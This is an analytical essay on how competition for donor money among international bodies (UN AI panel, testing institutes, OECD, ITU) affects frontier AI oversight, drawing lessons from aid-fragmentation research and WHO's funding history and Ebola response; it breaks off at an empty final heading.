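# Funding Competition among International Bodies and the Oversight of Frontier AI

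## The international bodies that watch frontier AI and how they are paid

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States or China. Since 2023, governments have created or adapted several international bodies to monitor these systems. They include a scientific panel and a yearly conference at the United Nations, a network of national testing institutes, and AI programmes inside older organisations such as the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy economies. Some of these bodies are funded largely by dues from member states, while others rely heavily on voluntary contributions that a few governments and foundations can stop making.

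In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke says he thinks this way of paying for the work splits it up inside the United Nations. Oweke negotiated on AI there for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The article describes UN entities with clashing mandates (tasks formally assigned by member states) competing for a "shrinking pot of donor contributions". According to Oweke, they fight over mandates, lobby governments against sister agencies and give self-serving procedural advice. This is an insider's testimony, without dated examples or sums of money, but the mechanism is specific enough to check. If it is real, it would matter well beyond the UN.

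### Four kinds of oversight

"Oversight" covers four activities, and two bodies that look like rivals may be doing different ones.

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research, which means gathering studies and judging what they show. Member states created the Panel through the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They asked its 40 experts for one summary report a year that informs policy without prescribing it, and excluded military AI from its scope. The experts' task does not include running experiments on models.

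Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by running them and measuring what they do, for example how much they can help a novice carry out a cyberattack. It gives away its testing software, Inspect. DSIT, the British ministry to which the institute belongs, calls Inspect an international reference point for such evaluations, though the ministry is assessing its own product.

Rule-setting ranges from loose principles to treaties and includes technical standards. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 that binds the states that ratify it. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a British count of some 254 AI standards that various organisations had adopted or were drafting.

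Enforcing means checking whether companies or states comply with rules and acting when they do not. The clearest example is the European Commission, which oversees compliance with the European Union's AI Act. No body does this worldwide. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel excludes rule-setting and enforcement from the Panel's role, and describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's yearly conference, as "not a regulatory or enforcement body". A working group of more than 40 UN entities considered the auditing of civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy as possible models in the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), but cautioned that AI systems are decentralised. That caution applies less to frontier AI, because so few firms develop it.

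### The bodies and their money

| Body | Mandate | Kind of oversight | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Yearly scientific report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Assessing | Staff from existing UN resources; gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with no amounts in its report |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yearly meeting of all UN member states and other interested parties | None directly; its discussions may lead to rules | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
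| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) | Focal point for digital technology across the UN; coordinates the Panel's secretariat | None directly; supports assessing | A few posts on the UN's regular budget; otherwise mostly voluntary money |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | UN agency for telecommunications, including technical standards | Rule-setting (voluntary standards) | Members' dues, voluntary contributions and sponsorships |
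| UNESCO | UN agency for education, science and culture; author of a recommendation on AI ethics | Rule-setting (non-binding) | Assessed dues and voluntary contributions |
| OECD | Economic policy research; AI principles of 2019; company reporting under a G7 code of conduct | Assessing and non-binding rule-setting | Members' dues and voluntary contributions |
| Council of Europe | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law; convention on AI | Rule-setting (binding on states that ratify) | Members' dues and voluntary contributions |
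| Network of national AI testing institutes | Common methods among national institutes | Testing | Each government pays for its own institute |
| International AI Safety Report | Recurring review of research on the safety of advanced AI | Assessing | Commissioned by the British government, whose institute hosted its secretariat for the 2024 interim edition |

Of these bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the least clear finances. In the founding resolution, member states told the Secretary-General to find staff for it "within existing resources and mandates". They also encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, on condition that these become public. In its preliminary report, the Panel (2026) thanked three governments and one philanthropic fund, and its secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its job without them.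 Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report does not give the amounts, separate cash from help in kind, or say whether the contributions came with conditions. They do not take this as evidence of capture. Without the figures, however, a reader cannot tell whether the loss of one donor could shut down the Panel.

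The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies took its current name in January 2025. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, describe an office that has a handful of secured posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding. They are well placed to know, because Manger handles global AI governance at the German foreign ministry and Germany is one of the Panel's donors. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *UNODET* page lists $4,389,264 in receipts for the office through one shared fund. The ITU is older and larger, and it discloses its funding more regularly. Its *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026), which the Secretary-General gave to the governing council, breaks down the cash received from these sources.

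The two newest bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, may also not be permanent. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both. Members could then close both bodies or give the UN a larger role in AI. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects the review between October 2027 and August 2028.

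### One contribution, four routes

Governments can pay an international body in several ways, and the differences are easiest to see from the perspective of its director. A hypothetical example is an agency with a mandate to study frontier AI that is about to receive $10 million from a government.

If the $10 million is an assessed contribution, it is the government's share of the dues under a scale that all members have agreed, and the agency can spend it on its whole programme. The members vote on the budget together, so no single government can direct how its own share is spent. After the vote, the head can hire permanent staff and assign them to a dull but necessary task that no donor would have picked. The head cannot enlarge the budget or add posts alone. When ODET was being set up, the Secretary-General asked for ten new posts, but the UN's advisory committee on budgets recommended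 against them because it wanted a map of existing coordinating bodies first. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, a digest of those budget papers, records that the General Assembly's budget committee followed the advice. The head also cannot make members pay on time. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that late and incomplete payments complicated the talks on the UN's 2026 budget.

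If the same government instead gives the $10 million as a voluntary contribution with no conditions, the head can spend it this year on anything within the mandate, which is more freedom than dues allow. But the government may not give again next year. A careful head will therefore avoid permanent contracts and five-year projects, and will consider how the donor government would react to a harsh report.

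Donors often restrict a gift to a particular purpose, which makes it earmarked funding. Suppose a $10 million agreement pays for a two-year study of AI in farming in three named countries. The agency's head can accept or refuse the money, choose the team, and perhaps keep 7 per cent, or $700,000, for headquarters costs. If the study then costs $8 million, the head cannot move the remaining $1.3 million to testing frontier models without the donor's consent. An agency that signs twenty such agreements ends up with a programme that nobody planned as a whole.

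The last route is a pooled fund, which several donors pay into and someone else allocates. Suppose three governments put in $10 million each. The agency's head applies to the fund's committee, as do the heads of four other agencies, and might receive $4 million or $14 million. No donor can tie its share to a particular report. The agencies still compete, but one committee reviews all their proposals and can compare any that are nearly identical, which a donor dealing with one agency at a time cannot do.

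A small fund of this sort already exists for AI. Donors had paid about $7.2 million into the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund by the end of 2024, including about $5.5 million that year, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025). Five UN entities, including ODET, take part. The fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists support for the Panel and the Dialogue under its AI governance window. Tucker and colleagues recommend ring-fenced or pooled money for the Panel, so that no government's gift is tied to a particular output. Pooling alone may not be enough, because the fund and the Panel's secretariat appear to share staff. The fund's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) names two officials as its contacts, and the Panel's report lists both as ODET staff in the secretariat, one of them under "Fundraising & Logistics". Such an arrangement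 separates donors from recipients but does much less to separate the fund from one of those recipients.

### Three alleged harms

Critics say funding competition, meaning rivalry for the same donors' money and for the mandates that attract it, does three kinds of damage.

Duplication occurs when two or more bodies do the same task and the second adds no useful check on the first. Repeating an assessment is often good science, so not all overlap is duplication. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel both review research on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the Panel, and Britain commissioned him to chair the Safety Report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. A shared chair makes the second review a weaker check. However, the Panel has members from every UN region, and its remit extends far beyond safety. The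 UN says the Panel fills a gap no other body addresses, though it has an interest in saying so. Kerry and colleagues defend overlap itself. They argue that several forums trying different things amount to natural experiments, and that if one stalls the others carry on. That argument is strong where the forums do try different things, but it gives little reason to have two bodies summarise the same papers in the same year.

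A gap is a necessary task that no international body does, or that none is paid to do. Independent assessment of AI capabilities and risks may be one. The Panel finds that the institutions needed for it "remain embryonic", and that most member states depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. A country without its own testing institute cannot ask the Panel for a test, because testing is not in the Panel's mandate.

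The last charge is self-serving advice, meaning advice, estimates or readings of the rules that favour the adviser's own budget or mandate. It is the hardest of the three to prove, because an official who tells governments that a new task belongs in the official's own office may be right. To show bias, someone has to compare the advice with an independent reading, or an agency's estimate with a count made by people who gain nothing from it.

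### Two rival explanations

If AI oversight is fragmented, the cause may be rivalry between states rather than money. On this view, governments set up forums with their allies and exclude their opponents, so rival blocs create separate forums. Kerry and colleagues see the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and expect little deep cooperation between the United States and China in bodies such as the UN. China signed the declaration from the first AI safety summit in 2023 but not the one from the Seoul summit that followed. Member states also declined a proposal to put a fund for AI capacity-building under the UN Secretariat, which Kerry and colleagues attribute to geopolitical tension and competing views of the UN's role. Oweke writes that more than eighty countries are working on national AI strategies or laws, and that the stronger ones hope others will copy theirs.

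The other alternative explanation is that companies control the information. Outsiders can study in depth only what a developer lets them see, and the Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. Assessors then rely on what the developers publish. Tucker and colleagues criticize the Panel's report for this, since it warns against developers grading their own systems but relies on developers' benchmark scores. If every assessor reads the same company documents, their reports will be similar whoever funds them, and gaps in testing will remain however much donors give.

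These explanations lead to different expectations. If money is the main cause, bodies should behave differently when donors change the way they pay. If the main cause is rivalry between states, the overlaps should follow alliances, and merging budgets will achieve little. If it is secrecy, the gaps should narrow only where the law forces companies to hand over information. Most likely, all three are at work at once, in which case their effects would be hard to separate.

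### Why compare with health and relief

AI oversight is too new to provide enough evidence on the effects of funding competition; the Panel first met in March 2026. Global health and humanitarian relief have the same basic arrangement, in which many agencies rely on a few donors and much of the money is voluntary and earmarked. Independent evaluators have studied the results in those fields for decades, including what happened after donors changed their funding to try to fix the problems.

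Company secrecy plays a much smaller part in health and relief work than in AI. A relief agency can usually inspect a flooded town if the government lets it in. If duplication and gaps appear in health and relief, and shrink when donors change how they pay, then competition for money can cause them without secrecy. The comparison can't rule out rivalry between states as a cause, because that rivalry is present in aid too. It also wouldn't show that competition for money has the same effect in AI, where the recorded sums for the UN's work are far smaller. Relief agencies deliver things an evaluator can count, such as tents and vaccine doses, but most of the bodies that watch frontier AI produce documents, and a redundant or slanted document is harder to notice than a missing tent.

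## How competition for donor money changes what agencies do

Funding competition can cause duplication, gaps and self-serving advice only through the choices of donors and the people who need their money. Development aid researchers have described those choices in some detail and tested parts of their account on decades of data.

### Credit, renewals and shared work

A minister who gives money to an international agency has to justify it at home. This is hard with dues and unrestricted gifts, because the agency pools contributions and nobody can trace one country's share to a result. Earmarked funding lets the minister point to a project and claim credit for it. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, give this as one reason why earmarked money grew from almost nothing in 1990 to about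 half of such organisations' resources in 2020. Donors also like to be seen in many places. Betteridge and Howes (2014), in *Does fragmentation make aid unpredictable?*, describe research that links scattered aid to broken spending plans. The researchers suspect that donors care more about being visible than about coordinating.

According to Heinzel and colleagues, competition for funds intensified because the number of development organisations grew faster than aid budgets. The organisations' staff now spend time raising money, looking after donors and writing reports for them, which leaves less time for projects. When a two-year grant pays an agency's salaries, its head needs the grant renewed and must have something to show the donor well before the two years are up, preferably something that carries the donor's name.

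Competition for donor money can discourage agencies from reporting bad news. *The Hard Challenge of Aid Coordination* (Bourguignon and Platteau, 2015) describes an agency that discovers local officials have stolen some of its money. If it reports the theft, every other agency benefits from the warning, but it bears the cost of the investigation alone. Its own funders may also punish it while rivals keep quiet about their losses. Bourguignon and Platteau point to the secrecy around many aid organisations as a sign that the risk is real. Cooley and Ron saw a similar reluctance to report failure in their study of relief contracts. Advice can become self-serving in this way through omission alone. Bourguignon and Platteau also fear that careless agencies, which hand out money quickly with few checks, will drive out careful ones or push them to drop their checks.

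Donors cannot claim credit for some kinds of work, such as maintaining a common database, agreeing on definitions or recording methods that failed. This work also helps an agency's competitors about as much as the agency that does it.

### Four agencies and a register

Suppose four agencies test frontier AI models and each has 10 units of money. They could build a shared register of test results, where each could see what the others had tried and which tests were unreliable. Every 10 units spent on the register are worth 4 to each agency, or 16 in all. An agency could instead spend its 10 units on a flagship project, such as a report under its own name, which is worth 12 to that agency and nothing to the other three. The numbers are invented, and "worth" covers both usefulness in the agency's work and help in winning the next grant.

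The table shows what one agency ends up with, depending on its own choice and how many of the other three pay into the register.

| Others paying into the register | This agency pays in | This agency builds a flagship |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 |
| One | 8 | 16 |
| Two | 12 | 20 |
| Three | 16 | 24 |

The flagship is better by 8 in every row, so it is the better choice for each agency head whatever the others do. All four heads can work this out, so nobody pays in and each agency ends up with 12. If all four had paid in, each would have had 16.

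The result is four flagships, which may well cover the same ground, and no register. The same decisions cause both the duplication and the gap. This can happen even if the four agencies belong to close allies and have full access to every model. Rivalry and secrecy would make it worse, because an agency might put a low value on results from a rival bloc's testers, and testers whom companies kept out would have little to enter in the register.

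In this example, merging the agencies produces the register only if all four merge. If they merge in pairs, each of the two new agencies has 20 units. Each collects the benefits that went to two of the old ones, so spending 10 units on the register is now worth 8 to it. The flagship is still worth 12, so each agency still chooses it. An agency formed from three of the four would get exactly 12 from the register and would have no reason to prefer it. An agency must capture more than three quarters of the shared benefit (12 divided by 16) before it will fund the register unprompted. Partial mergers may still save on offices and managers.

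A donor can reverse the agencies' choice without a merger by giving each one more than 8 for paying in, since the gap is 8 in every row. Four such rewards cost more than 32, while the register raises the total value by only 16, from 48 to 64, so a donor who had to find new money might reasonably refuse. But the donor can use money it already gives by renewing grants only for agencies that pay in, as long as losing the grant would cost an agency more than 8.

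The example assumes that each contribution is worth the same however many others there are. In Bourguignon and Platteau's model of coordination, the benefit to each participant instead grows as more join, so beyond some critical number joining is worthwhile without outside payment. A register could well behave like this, because the hundredth set of results allows far more comparisons than the first. Donors would then have to pay only until enough agencies had joined, whereas in the example they have to keep paying.

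The effect of a signed promise is less clear, because it does not change any number in the table. In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors promised to stop duplicating each other's aid and to concentrate on what each did best. Nunnenkamp, Öhler and Thiele (2011), in *Donor Coordination and Specialization*, checked whether they did so, using the budgets of 19 donors across about 140 countries and 24 sectors from 1998 to 2009. For each pair of donors, they compared the shares of their budgets that the two spent on a given sector in a given country, took the smaller share, and added these up across all sectors and countries, so that identical budgets score 1. If one donor spends 60 per cent of its budget on health in Mali and 40 per cent on schools there, and another spends 30 and 70 per cent, the overlap is 0.3 plus 0.4, or 0.7.

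Donors were no more specialised after 2005 than before, although they had promised to specialise. Overlap between them was higher than in 2004 in almost every year up to 2009, even after Nunnenkamp and colleagues allowed for changes in debt relief and direct support for government budgets. Part of that rise may be harmless, because their measure also counts donors as overlapping when they cooperate by jointly financing a programme.

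### Donors with a small share

The register is a common good that nobody pays for. Two World Bank economists, Knack and Rahman (2007), had earlier described the opposite problem, the depletion of a common good. *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients* models donors that run projects in a poor country and hire from its scarce supply of skilled government administrators to manage them. Each additional hire helps the donor's own projects, though less than the previous one did, and leaves the government with fewer capable people.

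A simplified version of the model shows why a donor's size matters. Suppose one hire does total damage *d*, spread evenly across all the projects in the country. A donor with a share *s* of those projects bears *s* × *d*. If it runs every project, it hires until the gain from another administrator falls below *d*. If it runs a tenth of them, it hires until the gain falls below a tenth of *d*, and other donors' projects bear nine tenths of the damage. Now suppose the donor also gives other donors' projects a weight *a* between 0 and 1. It then counts (*s* + *a*(1 − *s*)) × *d* as its own loss. For a donor with a tenth of the projects and a weight of one half, this is 0.55 × *d*, so it hires far fewer people. The model therefore predicts less hiring by donors with a large share and by donors that care about the whole country. The small donor is in the same position as the agency that gets only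 4 of the register's 16.

Knack and Rahman tested this by comparing aid-receiving countries on an index of bureaucratic quality. In the 2004 working-paper version, which covers 1982 to 2001, quality declined more where many donors each gave a small share of the aid and where less of the aid came through multilateral agencies. They use the multilateral share as a stand-in for donors' concern about the whole country. Their later chapter, *Donor fragmentation* (2008), adds evidence that scattered aid may distort government spending and hold back reforms of budget management.

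The pattern fits the model but does not prove it. An index of bureaucratic quality is only an indirect measure of how many people donors hired away. Donors may also have multiplied in countries whose governments were declining for other reasons.

### What earmarking costs

Heinzel and colleagues compared development projects that had at least some earmarked money with projects that ran on core funds alone, adjusting for country, sector and year of approval. Their data covered 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four smaller development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020.

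The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group rates the Bank's own work on each project from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 6 (very satisfactory). Earmarked projects scored about 0.07 points lower, a small difference, roughly equivalent to one project in fourteen dropping by a single grade. But among about 3,100 projects with cost records, those with earmarked money cost about one and a half times as much to supervise.

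The two results may be connected. Heinzel and colleagues suggest that the Bank can protect the quality of an earmarked investment project by putting more staff time into it. Loans that support a government's budget are shorter and leave less room for this. Their ratings seemed to fall further, although the samples were too small to be sure.

The main worry about such a comparison is that donors may earmark money for pet projects that would have gone badly anyway. To address this, Heinzel and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a project has earmarked money but should not otherwise affect how well it goes. They chose the share of projects with earmarked money among all loans of the same type in the same year. The gap in ratings then grew to more than 0.45. But the same method, taken literally, implies that earmarked projects cost around twenty times as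 much to supervise, and that estimate is only weakly significant. A difference that large is not believable, which suggests that the instrument reflects something else about the types of loan, so the simple comparison is the safer guide.

Earmarking lowered the ratings of the Bank's own performance but made no clear difference to project outcomes. Among the five organisations, the drop in ratings was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development the estimate was in the opposite direction, perhaps because its arrangements for raising core money are more flexible. The best-supported conclusion is that earmarking made these organisations spend more effort to get similar results. Heinzel and colleagues think they have understated the burden, because they counted costs project by project and missed those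 that fall on an organisation as a whole.

Their study measures the drawbacks of donor control rather than competition directly. They also attribute part of the growth in earmarking to governments' diverging aims after the Cold War and to the rise of China as a donor. Governments that cannot agree on a common budget restrict how their own contributions can be used, and agencies then compete for those contributions. State rivalry is therefore partly a cause of funding competition, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

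### How many donors are too many

Competition may do good as well as harm. Han and Koenig-Archibugi (2015), in *Aid fragmentation or aid pluralism?*, studied child survival in developing countries between 1990 and 2010 and found that countries with a moderate number of health donors did better than countries with few or many. They argue that several donors bring a wider range of views, which helps a country choose better policies, but that with too many donors, the burden of dealing with them all outweighs this benefit. They estimated the relationship with the generalised method of moments, which economists often use when cause and effect may run in both directions.

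Findings can also depend on the level at which researchers count donors. In *Harmony or Cacophony?* (2024), a comparison of 152 countries suggests that more fragmented aid can help child survival and improve governance. Within Sierra Leone and Nigeria, places with more donors also had better governance, but their health outcomes were worse. A national total does not show whether ten donors work in ten districts or all run clinics in the same one. Donors may also have gone to the places where people were sickest, in which case the local health results would be weak evidence of the donors' effect.

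*Aid Fragmentation and Corruption*, a study of individual projects in Afghanistan, reaches a firmer conclusion against fragmentation. Aid from a single donor could significantly reduce corruption, while projects in places with several donors could make corruption easier, especially if they involved infrastructure and physical goods. Bourguignon and Platteau offer a plausible reason. An agency that catches a local leader stealing can cut off its money, but the leader can turn to another agency that doesn't know about the theft.

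Results also depend on how "fragmented" is defined. Two countries might each have ten donors. In the first, one donor gives 91 per cent of the aid and the others give 1 per cent each. In the second, every donor gives 10 per cent. The two countries are equally fragmented by number of donors. Another common measure, the chance that two dollars picked at random came from different donors, is about 17 per cent in the first country and 90 per cent in the second. The two countries also differ greatly under the theory, because the donor with 91 per cent bears most of the damage it does, and a body with that share of the register's benefits would pay for the register. No donor in the second country is in that position.

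Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa argue on the development-research site GlobalDev that the scientific case against donor fragmentation is partial and weak, because studies have concentrated on the poorest countries' bureaucracies or relied on a particular choice of measure. That is a fair criticism of any general claim that more donors are worse. It applies less to the narrower claim that players with small shares neglect common goods, for which share is the right measure.

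### When overlap is useful

There is a good argument for having more than one body do the same job. The only agency in a field can be slow or timid without losing funding, because its donors have nowhere else to go. A second agency lets donors compare the two and move their money. Rivalry can also push agencies to specialise, because it is easier to raise money for something that nobody else offers. Poor countries gain some independence too. Bourguignon and Platteau count the loss of competition among donors as a drawback of coordination for recipient governments, which have to accept the terms of a united group of donors.

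Competition improves agencies only if somebody chooses between them. The blog post *Why is fragmentation a problem?* draws on evolution to argue that fragmentation may supply variation, but that nothing in the aid system then drives out the bad and expands the good. Customers leave a bad shop, but the people who receive aid seldom pay for it, and the people who pay seldom see the result. In the worked example, donors need a shared register of results to know which of four agencies tests models best, and competing agencies fail to build one. Competition for money can therefore leave donors without the information they need to choose between agencies.

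An outsider can tell whether an overlap between agencies is useful. When two agencies test the same model for the same danger, the second is a real check only if it could have reached a different answer, with its own tests, staff and access to the model. If it worked from the first agency's report, or if both relied on the developer's figures, their agreement adds very little. Someone should also have compared the two results, and over the years at least a few comparisons should have led to a correction, a better test or a grant that went elsewhere. If a decade of parallel reports has produced none of these, the overlap is duplication, however good each report is.

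Two agencies that ask the same overworked ministry for the same figures also use up its limited capacity, which is a common resource like the one donors share in Knack and Rahman's model. A second opinion has to be useful enough to justify that burden on the ministry.

The claim about specialisation can be checked too. If rivalry pushes bodies into separate niches, their programmes should overlap less over time. Nunnenkamp and colleagues' measure of overlap among donors would work equally well for agencies. By that measure, overlap among donors increased after 2005.

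## The World Health Organization: earmarked budgets and the 2014 Ebola outbreak

The history of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, shows how one organisation changed as voluntary contributions gradually replaced dues. Its late response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a public failure, and outside experts investigated the causes.

### From dues to gifts

When governments founded WHO in 1948, their dues paid for all of its work, according to The Sun Malaysia. The share of its budget covered by dues fell over the following decades. The figures below also draw on two journal articles, *Strengthening the COVID-19 pandemic response, global leadership, and international cooperation* and *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization*; Sridhar and Woods's *Trojan Multilateralism* (2013); and an analysis in the online magazine Think Global Health.

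| Period | Share of WHO's money from dues | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 100% | The Sun Malaysia |
| 1971 | 62% | *Strengthening the COVID-19 pandemic response, global leadership, and international cooperation* |
| 1990 | 46% | *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* |
| 1998–99 | 51% | Sridhar and Woods |
| 2008–09 | 23% | Sridhar and Woods |
| 2016–17 | 21% | *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* |
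| 2020–21 | 16% | The Sun Malaysia |
| 2024–25 | 13% | Think Global Health |

Some of these figures are shares of the approved budget and others are shares of actual revenue, which may be why the share seems to recover in the 1990s. The long-term decline is still clear.

Governments caused part of this shift by refusing for years to raise dues even in line with inflation, a policy diplomats call zero nominal growth. Donors caused the rest by giving more. Sridhar and Woods put WHO's two-year budget at about $1.6 billion in 1998–99 and $4.2 billion in 2008–09. With the shares in the table, these totals imply that core income rose from roughly $840 million to $960 million, while voluntary money quadrupled from about $800 million to nearly $3.3 billion. By 2008–09, WHO's members collectively decided how less than a quarter of its budget was spent.

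In 2008–09 the core budget, which members set together, put 25 per cent into infectious disease and 8 per cent into non-communicable disease, such as cancer and heart disease, a ratio of about three to one. Donors acting separately put 60 per cent of their voluntary money into infectious disease and 3.9 per cent into non-communicable disease, a ratio of about fifteen to one. Sridhar and Woods consider the core budget roughly in line with the world's burden of illness. That seems generous, since non-communicable diseases already caused most deaths, but donors' spending matched the burden much less closely.

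Sridhar and Woods call this kind of giving "Trojan multilateralism", because the money appears to support a common institution but serves the aims of individual governments. They link it to the success of two newer bodies, the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the vaccine alliance Gavi. Both have narrow goals and results that donors can count, and donors came to want the same from WHO. Yet these rivals rely on work that only a body like WHO does, such as agreeing on health regulations and pooling every country's disease reports. Sridhar and Woods warned in 2013, the year the Ebola outbreak in West Africa began, that global monitoring might suffer.

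### What the Ebola inquiry blamed

In April 2014 WHO officials told a press conference that the Ebola outbreak was unprecedented, but no international mobilisation followed. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity with staff in the region, had also warned about the outbreak. Further warnings between about May and July brought no adequate response. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an international emergency on 8 August, almost five months after the outbreak took hold, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). By the following May, Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people.

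At the request of WHO's executive board, an outside panel examined why the emergency declaration came so late (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015). It did not include lack of money among the reasons. The panel found that weak health systems and unreliable reports made the risk hard to judge, and that some national authorities at first denied the cases. WHO's leaders worried about challenging governments and damaging the affected countries' trade, and they had been criticized for declaring an emergency over the 2009 influenza pandemic. Experienced staff at headquarters, in the Africa office and in the field sent warnings, but these either did not reach senior leaders or did not convince them. The panel suspected that senior leaders hoped to manage the crisis through diplomacy.

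WHO's structure explains its delay in declaring an emergency better than its funding does. A richer WHO with the same leaders might well have waited just as long, because declaring an emergency takes little money and the warnings had already arrived. Dependence on donors doesn't explain the timidity either, because the governments that WHO was reluctant to upset were chiefly those of poor countries with Ebola. Sridhar and Woods describe six regional offices, each headed by a director whom the region's governments elect and who appoints WHO's representatives in those countries. A representative who contradicts a health minister may therefore be contradicting one of the people who chose the representative's boss. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel heard complaints that WHO was too close to some governments, and asked that representatives have firm backing when governments challenge them.

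The panel's account of how WHO was equipped to respond includes its funding. Less than a quarter of the budget came from dues, and donors had restricted how WHO could use most of the rest. The budget line for outbreaks and crises had no core funding, whereas the nuclear inspectorate pays for most of its inspections out of dues. Donors gave considerable sums for emergencies every year, but WHO could not count on having money when one began. Budget cuts had also considerably reduced the Africa office's staff between 2011 and 2013, leaving fewer than ten people in its core team for outbreaks and emergencies across the region.

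Donors' enthusiasm for infectious disease had not filled this gap, even though Ebola is an infectious disease. The panel did not blame the weak response on money alone. Country offices complained that headquarters and regional offices released emergency funds slowly or not at all. Only 64 governments had told WHO that they had the surveillance and response capacities that the International Health Regulations require. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions beyond WHO's advice, which punished the countries that reported cases.

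The panel also did not list competition between agencies among the causes of the delay, so the episode is weak evidence about competition for funds itself. It is still good evidence that frozen dues and earmarking leave preparedness short of money.

### The repairs

Some governments and experts wanted a new agency for health emergencies. The panel advised repairing WHO instead. It estimated that a new agency would take one to two years to create and cost at least $100 million to set up, plus another $100 million a year in overheads. The new agency would also still have depended on WHO's expertise.

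Member states agreed, and the resulting Health Emergencies Programme was to have one line of authority, one workforce and one budget, under a head with the rank of Deputy Director-General. WHO's *Status of implementation of the recommendations* (2024) records that in 2016 they also set up an independent committee to oversee it. The programme handled 72 emergencies in 2023, according to Malay Mail (2024).

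Part of the emergencies programme's design has since been weakened, and not for lack of money. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, quotes the oversight committee's latest report. The committee objects that regional directors have regained authority over staff and budgets in emergencies, and that the Director-General now appoints the programme's head directly, at a lower rank. It believes this substantially reduces the post's authority.

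The second repair was a contingency fund that the Director-General could spend as soon as an outbreak began. Its target was $100 million, all from voluntary contributions, the kind of funding that member states were trying to make WHO less dependent on. Donors treated the fund much as the agencies in the last section treated the shared register. In 2025 WHO released $29.4 million from it for 24 emergencies and received $10.6 million in new contributions, according to the WHO reports that Ramakrishnan cites. By April 2026 the fund held $17.6 million.

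Member states took longer to reform the dues. In 2015 they rejected a 5 per cent rise. In 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, they agreed to raise dues in steps to half of the base budget by 2030–31. They approved a 20 per cent increase for 2024–25 and, in May 2025, a second increase that WHO (2025) called historic. Chakamba (2025), in *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*, puts the second increase at about $180 million over two years.

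In November 2024, WHO opened its first "investment round", a campaign to raise $7.1 billion in multi-year pledges. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng (2024), in *WHO's 'Investment Round'*, point out that it imitates the way WHO's competitors Gavi and the Global Fund raise money. WHO hoped for more flexible funding, but Think Global Health reports that only 8 per cent of the $2.5 billion in voluntary money that went to its programme budget in 2025 was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme.

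### The American withdrawal

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States out of WHO. For 2024–25 the country owed $260 million in dues and had pledged $698 million in voluntary contributions, together 14 per cent of the programme budget, according to The Week's *WHO eyes fresh cash inflows as funding pressures mount after US exit* (2025). Member states cut the planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that the reduced budget was still $420 million short in May 2026. Emergency operations, which rely on separate appeals to donors, lacked a further $553 million.

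WHO had 9,457 staff in December 2024, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026*. About 2,507 had left by mid-March 2026, about half of them because WHO had abolished their posts.

The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the executive board that WHO had kept its lifesaving work going (UN News, 2026). The emergencies programme seems to have had little protection from staff reductions. Its workforce shrank by 23 per cent, about as much as WHO's as a whole. In December 2024, 86 per cent of the 28 crisis settings where WHO was coordinating health agencies had a dedicated, trained coordinator. A year later, 75 per cent of 24 settings had one. The oversight committee warned that WHO risked repeating what it did after the 2008 recession, when it gave emergency work a lower priority.

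WHO decided which functions to protect by asking who else could perform them. According to Think Global Health, it kept setting standards and convening governments, and it kept direct work in emergencies where nobody else could do it. It stopped leading certain clinical trials in tuberculosis and newborn health, and left some protection work in humanitarian crises to the UN Population Fund and UNICEF, which had clearer mandates. The shortage of money therefore reduced some overlap, at least by WHO's own description of what it gave up.

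WHO will also help decide what other bodies should give up. *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* announced that in May 2026 member states had asked WHO to host talks on fragmentation and duplication in global health. WHO is itself one of the overlapping bodies. Critics complain that the talks avoid the mandates of existing institutions, the issue that a host with its own mandate to defend would be least likely to press.

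### Ebola again

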